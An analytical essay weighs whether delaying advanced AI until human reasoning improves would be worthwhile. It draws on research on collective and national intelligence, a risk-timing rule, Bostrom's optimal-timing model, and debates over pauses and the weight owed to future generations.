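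Knowing the other side's ability can even make cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence and found that they cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. Governments and companies usually have some idea of their rivals' abilities, so the original experiment may overstate how readily capable groups would cooperate with others.

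### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

A committee's success might depend less on how clever its members are than on how well they work together. Anita Woolley and four colleagues made a strong version of this claim in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They gave a range of tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five, and groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. They called the statistical factor behind this pattern *c*, by analogy with *g*. It did not correlate strongly with the average intelligence of a group's members or with that of its cleverest member.

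If they are right, a population could gain several IQ points without its committees and cabinets working any better. But other researchers dispute that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation in group performance. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, defended the original finding.

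Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) noted in *g versus c* that Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded in every attempt to reproduce the collective intelligence factor, c, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. When they pooled the studies that had used c to predict how groups would do on a separate task, the average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. However, the IQ figure came from only 366 groups, and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

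Earlier research is more favourable to individual intelligence. Rowe and colleagues combined three older meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and their group's performance. They recommend that organisations keep measuring individual intelligence until independent researchers reproduce the group factor.

Supporters of the group factor have since pooled more data. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) covers 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and finds a robust factor. Groups with more women scored higher, apparently because their members were better at reading other people's feelings. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analyses 22 studies with the same number of people and groups, and divides the factor into memory, attention and reasoning. It seems to reanalyse the same data, so it does not settle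 whether independent teams would find the factor.

The older correlation of 0.28 allows a rough estimate of how much a rise in average ability could improve group performance. If people join groups of four at random, the groups' average IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points (15 ÷ √4). A rise of 3 points is 0.4 standard deviations, so it would improve group performance by about 0.11 standard deviations. This is slightly more than the 0.04 to 0.09 estimated earlier for individual forecasts. If the true correlation is 0.06, the improvement is only about 0.02.

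### National test scores

The economist Garett Jones, in *Hive Mind*, argues that a nation's average test score matters much more than a person's own. Countries in the top tenth for test scores are about eight times as rich as those in the bottom tenth, yet within a country test scores predict income only moderately well. Quartz's *having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you* gives the figures behind this "paradox of IQ". One extra IQ point goes with about 1% more income within a country but about 6% more between countries. A 15-point difference therefore goes with 16% more income within a country and 2.4 times as much between countries.

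Jones attributes the gap to the benefits that able people bring to others. They save more, which pays for machines that everyone can use. They cooperate more, which helps build honest governments and productive firms. They remember more about public affairs, so politicians face better-informed voters. They also work well together on products that a single mistake could ruin, such as computer chips.

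Experiments support some of this. In one study that Jones describes, pairs of students negotiated a lease between a shopping-mall developer and a large store. Pairs with higher scores on a business school admissions test found more ways to make the deal valuable for both sides. In a simpler exercise, where students only haggled over the price of tin, higher scorers did no better. Negotiations over AI are complicated, so ability might help there too, if both sides want an agreement.

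The national figures are much less convincing, partly because many come from a poor database. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published it in 2002, claiming to estimate each country's average IQ. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that some national samples included too many children or people from rural areas. Jelte Wicherts and others could not reproduce the very low estimates for African countries, and Wicherts thinks later versions of the database inherited many of its flaws.

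Jones and Niklas Potrafke's *Human Capital and National Institutional Quality* (2014) uses this database and finds that countries with higher scores protect property rights better. The pattern also held for scores from international school tests, so bad data cannot explain the whole correlation.

Good government might cause high test scores instead of resulting from them, because a well-run country can afford good schools, iodised salt and clean water, all of which raise scores. Even Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, whose research on test scores and growth Jones relies on, warned that simple comparisons between countries seem to overstate the effect of scores.

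Following the same countries over time removes the effect of lasting differences between them. *From Education to Democracy?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) did this for schooling and democracy in 108 countries between 1965 and 2000. Across countries, an extra year of schooling went with a democracy score 0.027 higher five years later, on a scale from 0 to 1, but for changes within each country the figure was −0.005. Countries that had educated their people faster were no more likely to become democratic.

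The margin of error on the second figure is about 0.037 either way, wide enough to include the first, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Acemoglu and colleagues also leave open the possibility that education affects democracy over 50 or 100 years. They measured years of schooling rather than reasoning ability, and a country can become more democratic without making better decisions. Still, if the benefit takes 50 years to appear, a ten-year delay would capture little of it.

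A similar comparison for wealth gives a more positive answer. Rindermann and Becker (2018), in *FLynn-effect and economic growth*, compared the rises in test scores collected by Pietschnig and Voracek with later economic growth in up to 28 countries. Growth tended to be faster after scores had risen, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 at lags of 5 to 15 years when they analysed all countries together.

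Better schools or recovery from a war could have raised both scores and incomes. A five-year lag also seems too short for higher scores among teenagers and young adults to transform an economy. And even if higher scores did make countries richer, a richer country might build a dangerous technology sooner without handling it better.

### Who decides about AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems decide when to train and release them, within whatever limits governments set. Most citizens will never vote on whether to run a particular system. A dozen or so people could make the most important choices, and they are already far above average in ability and education. A rise of a point or two in the public's average score would barely change who makes those choices.

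These people also face competition. An executive may believe that everyone should slow down but expect rivals to overtake any company that does so alone. Amodei, for example, wants speed limits but has called a pause infeasible. Officials in rival countries can face the same problem. Better reasoning may help them see the danger more clearly, but it can also make them more aware that stopping alone would leave them behind.

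The payoffs in the cooperation experiment show how a rule can produce cooperation when intelligence alone does not. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does: 50 instead of 48 against a cooperator, and 25 instead of 12 against a defector. A perfect reasoner who cared only about points would defect. Now suppose an inspector fines every defector 15 points. Defecting then earns 35 instead of 48 against a cooperator and 10 instead of 12 against a defector, so the same player would cooperate without having become any smarter.

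Real inspections are harder, because governments have to agree on the rules, detect cheating and impose penalties on powerful companies or countries. More capable people would probably design better institutions to do this. Voters can also put pressure on leaders who would otherwise ignore a risk. The public's reasoning therefore matters, but only through elections, laws and public pressure, and any of these can fail.

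This weakens the trend argument more than it weakens the general case for better decision-making. Within a few years, governments could set up an inspection system or protect employees who report dangers. If these measures would improve decisions about AI more than a small rise in average ability would, a delay should be long enough to put them in place but need not last until a more intelligent generation takes over.

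### The record of the twentieth century

Average test scores rose through one of the most violent centuries in history. The fastest rise that Pietschnig and Voracek found ended in 1935, shortly before the Second World War. Most of the people tested were young and were not running governments in 1939. But scores kept rising through the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

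The same period included some of humanity's best collective decisions. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox, with support from both superpowers. Health workers traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply.

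Largely the same generation of leaders and voters faced ozone depletion and climate change, so a difference in intelligence cannot explain why the ozone effort did so much better. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Companies could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer fairly cheaply, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The cost of acting and treaty design probably mattered more than anyone's ability to understand the science.

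History is therefore evidence against the claim that rising scores reliably produce wise decisions, but it cannot show that rising scores made no difference. Nobody knows how the Cold War would have gone if scores had stayed at their 1909 level, and the stakes rose along with the scores, because earlier generations had no nuclear weapons. Better reasoning might have contributed to the long peace between the great powers after 1945, but fear of nuclear war, new international institutions and luck could also explain it.

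There are also too few cases to detect a moderate improvement. Suppose better reasoning raised the chance of handling a global danger well from 50% to 60%, a very valuable change. To detect that change reliably, researchers would need almost 400 comparable decisions from before it and almost 400 from after. The twentieth century had perhaps a few dozen, and historians would disagree about which of them went well.

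Measures of institutions offer a more systematic check on recent decades. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters such as fair elections, independent courts and limits on leaders' power. According to its 2025 report, the level of democracy experienced by the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1985 level. This average weights countries by population, so India's decline has a large effect on it.

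Experts may also have become more pessimistic. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline. Even if they are right, democratic institutions have mostly held steady in recent years, whereas Christiano's hopes for education and public discussion would lead us to expect improvement. Over the same 40 years, cohort replacement probably raised average scores among adults by several points in most countries with good data.

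## How much improvement would make waiting worthwhile

Waiting makes sense only while it makes the risk of launching advanced AI fall faster than other dangers accumulate. If better reasoning were the only benefit, a steady rise at the twentieth-century rate could justify a long wait for the sake of civilization's survival, but probably not for the sake of people alive today. Adults seem likely to make smaller gains in the next few decades, and these would hardly matter for either purpose.

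### A rule for when to stop waiting

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as one where nuclear war could start in any year. Transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as launching a superintelligence.

Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes during a delay. Let r be the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, and suppose r shrinks at a proportional rate of k a year. The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch after t years is:

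S = exp(−m × t) × (1 − r)

Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion m and raises the second by a proportion k × r ÷ (1 − r). It therefore pays to wait while:

k × r ÷ (1 − r) > m

The best moment to launch is when r has fallen to m ÷ (m + k).

Bostrom credits a model of this kind to Binder, who published it in 2021. For example, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the rule is to launch once the risk is down to about 1%, which would take 29 years from a starting point of 20%. A government that feared for its own survival might put its background hazard at 1% a year, and it would launch at a risk of about 9%. A safety advance that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could lead that government to launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

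### Applying the rule to reasoning gains

Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Then r ÷ (1 − r) is 0.25, so k has to be more than four times m. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is a hazard of 2.5% a year, so waiting for that person's sake requires k above 10% a year. If the hazard to civilization is 0.1% a year, waiting for civilization's sake requires k above only 0.4% a year.

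Suppose that one standard deviation of better reasoning, or 15 IQ points, would halve the launch risk. A rise of 0.3 points a year is 0.02 standard deviations, so k is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4% a year. That is far too little to justify waiting for the average person's sake. For civilization's sake, it justifies waiting about 79 years, by which time the launch risk would be just under 7%. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would rise from 80% to 86%.

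Adults will probably not improve that fast. If young people's scores stay flat, the adult average rises by only about 0.15 points a year at first, and less later. Under the rule, the best wait is then about 11 years at the lower hazard, which raises the chance of survival only from 80.0% to 80.3%. If only half of the gain in scores reflects real ability, k starts at 0.35% and there is no reason to wait. If adults' scores fall, k from this source is negative, and each year of delay makes the launch more dangerous.

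Nobody has measured how much better reasoning would reduce the risk, so it helps to turn the question round. The table shows how much one standard deviation of better reasoning would have to cut a 20% launch risk before waiting starts to pay:

| Yearly rise in IQ points | For civilization (m = 0.1%) | For people alive today (m = 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the twentieth-century rate | 18% | 99.3% |
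| 0.125, the ten-year average for adults if youth scores stay flat | 38% | more than 99.99% |

An 18% cut is easy to believe and a 38% cut is possible, but a 99% cut is implausible, because intelligence only weakly predicts accurate forecasts and seems to do little to reduce myside bias.

### What the rule leaves out

The biggest omission is the value of life before the launch. The rule is based only on the chance of reaching a successful launch, so it always favors launching eventually, however dangerous that is. If the launch risk were 99% and never fell, the rule would favor launching immediately, because waiting would only add the risk of another catastrophe happening first. But a civilization with a hazard of 0.1% a year from other catastrophes could expect to last about 1,000 years without advanced AI, and people might reasonably prefer those years to a 1% chance of something better.

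The rule also treats every failed launch as equally bad. Some readers of Bostrom's paper pointed out that a launch could lead to something worse than extinction, such as most people living under the permanent control of a few. Accounting for such outcomes favours waiting longer.

Only dangers that a successful launch would remove should count towards m. If superintelligence could not prevent a certain kind of war, the risk of that war is no reason to hurry. The hazard may also change over time. Bostrom describes a 2020 paper in which Aschenbrenner argues that humanity can already build weapons capable of destroying it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this dangerous period. This is an argument against slowing the whole economy, and it counts against delaying AI alone only to the extent that AI would have produced the growth.

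### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* values life before the launch, but it counts only people who already exist. It assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years after a successful launch, because medicine would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40.

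When people can also choose to wait, the answer depends on how quickly the risk falls. These are some of Bostrom's results, with the risk of launching now along the top:

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
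| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |
| 99% | Wait 9.5 months | Wait 11.9 months | Wait 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at rates in between. If the risk hardly falls, people die during the delay for little gain in safety. If it falls very quickly, the launch soon becomes safe enough that there is no reason to wait longer.

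Reasoning gains would be at the slow end. With a k of 1.4% a year, Bostrom's formula recommends waiting only if the risk of launching now is above about 62%. At the adults' initial pace of 0.15 points a year, the threshold is about 76%. Someone who puts the risk that high might still want to wait for better reasoners, but would have much stronger reasons to want better safety research.

When progress is slow, the best launch time also depends heavily on what people value. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch now. If people discount future years at 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years, because the centuries after a launch count for much less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. And if people value extra years less the more of them they already have, the best wait is 4.4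 years. The trend argument depends on slow improvements like this one, so no single figure from the model can settle whether the argument works.

About 62 million people die each year, and a successful superintelligence might save many of them. Old and sick people would therefore lose more by waiting than healthy young people would. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay.

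A medical breakthrough could strengthen the case for waiting more than a rise in test scores would. If better medicine cut individual mortality from 2.5% to 0.25% a year, the simple rule would require a k of only 1% at a launch risk of 20%. The twentieth-century rate of improvement would then justify waiting about 19 years, even for the sake of people alive today.

### Pausing once capable systems exist

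In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can study that system and use it in the research. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then drops to between 5% and 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%.

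These assumptions favour fast development followed by a short pause just before the launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose a launch today would have a 50% risk, capable systems are five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after they arrive is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be to skip the five-year wait and take the same pause straight away.

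A pause of 1.3 years would add only about 0.2 IQ points to the adult average, so almost all of its value comes from research. The timing of the pause depends on Bostrom's guess that progress comes in a burst and then slows down. If researchers needed decades of basic theory, a short pause at the end would come too late.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to schedule a fixed-length pause for safety research. During a later pause, stronger models can make the research more productive, and developers have less time afterward to change their systems in ways that make the findings obsolete. But an early pause protects against dangers that arise sooner. In one example, a company uses its 12-month lead over rivals to pause and moves its research computing to safety. Its safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual.

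Testing can make a pause more useful even if it doesn't make the system any safer. Bostrom models a developer who does not know whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that time. Such tests can reveal a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it keeps failing, so a fixed launch date would be a mistake. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

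### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt military projects and so push research into secret programmes. Hardware could keep improving, which would allow a sudden and dangerous jump in AI once the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require intrusive surveillance, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

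The trend argument is particularly open to the danger of endless delay. If each generation reasons better than the one before, every generation can use that as a reason to leave the decision to the next. The timing rule avoids this by setting a level of risk at which to launch, but people could always dispute whether they had reached that level.

One critic replied that several items on Bostrom's list describe only a failed pause, so they aren't arguments against a successful one. That is fair, but governments can only attempt a pause, so they have to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, which depend heavily on how the pause comes about.

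He sees the fewest dangers in a pause by a single company that is ahead of its rivals. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are at most a few months ahead, so it would be short. A government ban could last longer, but with more risk of bad rules or of research moving into the military. An international ban could prevent countries from taking over one another's projects, but it would be the hardest kind to end. A delay long enough for one generation to replace another would almost certainly need an international ban.

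### Counting future generations

The most common objection to Bostrom's model is that it leaves out people not yet born. Oliver Habryka, in an online discussion with Bostrom, compared its outlook to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy and for the world to continue.

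Bostrom replied that he was working out the consequences of this outlook as one part of a broader view, and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but said concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

Even a modest concern for later generations can make the wait much longer. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%, and people's remaining life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008. The calculation shows how long such people would be willing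 to wait, not which delay would be best for their descendants.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That requirement would be a reason to wait however well people reasoned, although their agreement would not mean much unless they understood the question.

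Concern for the distant future need not favour delay, however. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that an AI takeover would differ from an asteroid that wiped out all complex life, because the AI systems might go on to build a civilization of great value. If half of all failed launches turned out this way, someone who cared only about the long-term future would treat a 20% risk as a 10% risk, and k would have to exceed 0.9% a year instead of 0.4% to justify waiting. But nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences or value anything worthwhile, and a takeover could still kill everyone alive.

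### Grounds for delay that need no trend

The timing rule depends on how fast the risk falls, whatever the cause. Better reasoning is only one possible cause, and probably a weak one. If safety research cut the launch risk by 10% a year, test scores would have to rise by about 2.3 points a year to have the same effect, roughly eight times their twentieth-century rate.

A single reform could also justify a delay. Suppose two years of negotiations produced an inspection treaty that cut the launch risk from 20% to 15%. For someone concerned with civilization's survival, the chance of success would rise from 80% to 85%. Even with a hazard of 2.5% a year, it would rise slightly, to 81%. Better reasoning would take about 21 years to cut the risk as much, even if scores rose at the twentieth-century rate and each standard deviation of improvement halved the risk.

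Even if people reasoned no better than they do now, they could also run safety tests, pass new laws and do the slow philosophical work that Dai hopes for.

People might also become better prepared by using today's AI. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that with more time, governments could adopt AI tools that improve their decisions. It also warns that AI-generated misinformation could make it harder for people to agree on good policies, but it expects the benefits to be larger.

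None of these improvements happens automatically. If companies spent a pause stockpiling computer chips and governments never agreed on inspections, k could be close to zero or negative. Anyone who proposes a delay on these grounds has to explain who will make these improvements and how others can tell whether they are succeeding.

### Why falling scores could support haste or caution

If people are getting worse at reasoning, one response is to decide about AI soon, before they get any worse. Another is to put off such a dangerous step until they recover. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader could see why someone might gamble on superintelligence if civilization seemed unable to fix its problems any other way, but thought a civilization in such poor shape should probably not launch it at all.

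Part of the disagreement is over whether the current level of reasoning or its trend matters more. Poor reasoning today means a higher launch risk, so there is more to gain from reducing it. At a launch risk of 50%, k has to exceed only m, rather than four times m, for waiting to be worthwhile. But if reasoning keeps declining, k is smaller and each year of delay achieves less.

The effect of a decline also depends on the background hazard. The next table assumes a 20% launch risk that safety research lowers by 10% a year, and again supposes that one standard deviation of better reasoning halves the risk:

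| Adults' average score | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.2 points a year | None | 31 years |
| Stays the same | 5 months | 29 years |
| Rises by 0.3 points a year | 14 months | 27 years |

For people alive today, safety research is only just fast enough to justify waiting, and a small decline in reasoning would make waiting no longer worthwhile. For civilization, waiting is clearly worthwhile in all three cases, and risk takes longer to fall to an acceptable level if reasoning declines. Rising scores would therefore shorten the best delay for civilization, whereas the trend argument seems to imply that they would lengthen it.

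The argument for acting quickly also depends on adults' reasoning getting worse soon. Even if young people's scores keep falling by 2 points a decade, the adult average will barely change by 2036, so declining school results are a poor reason to rush a decision that could wait ten years.
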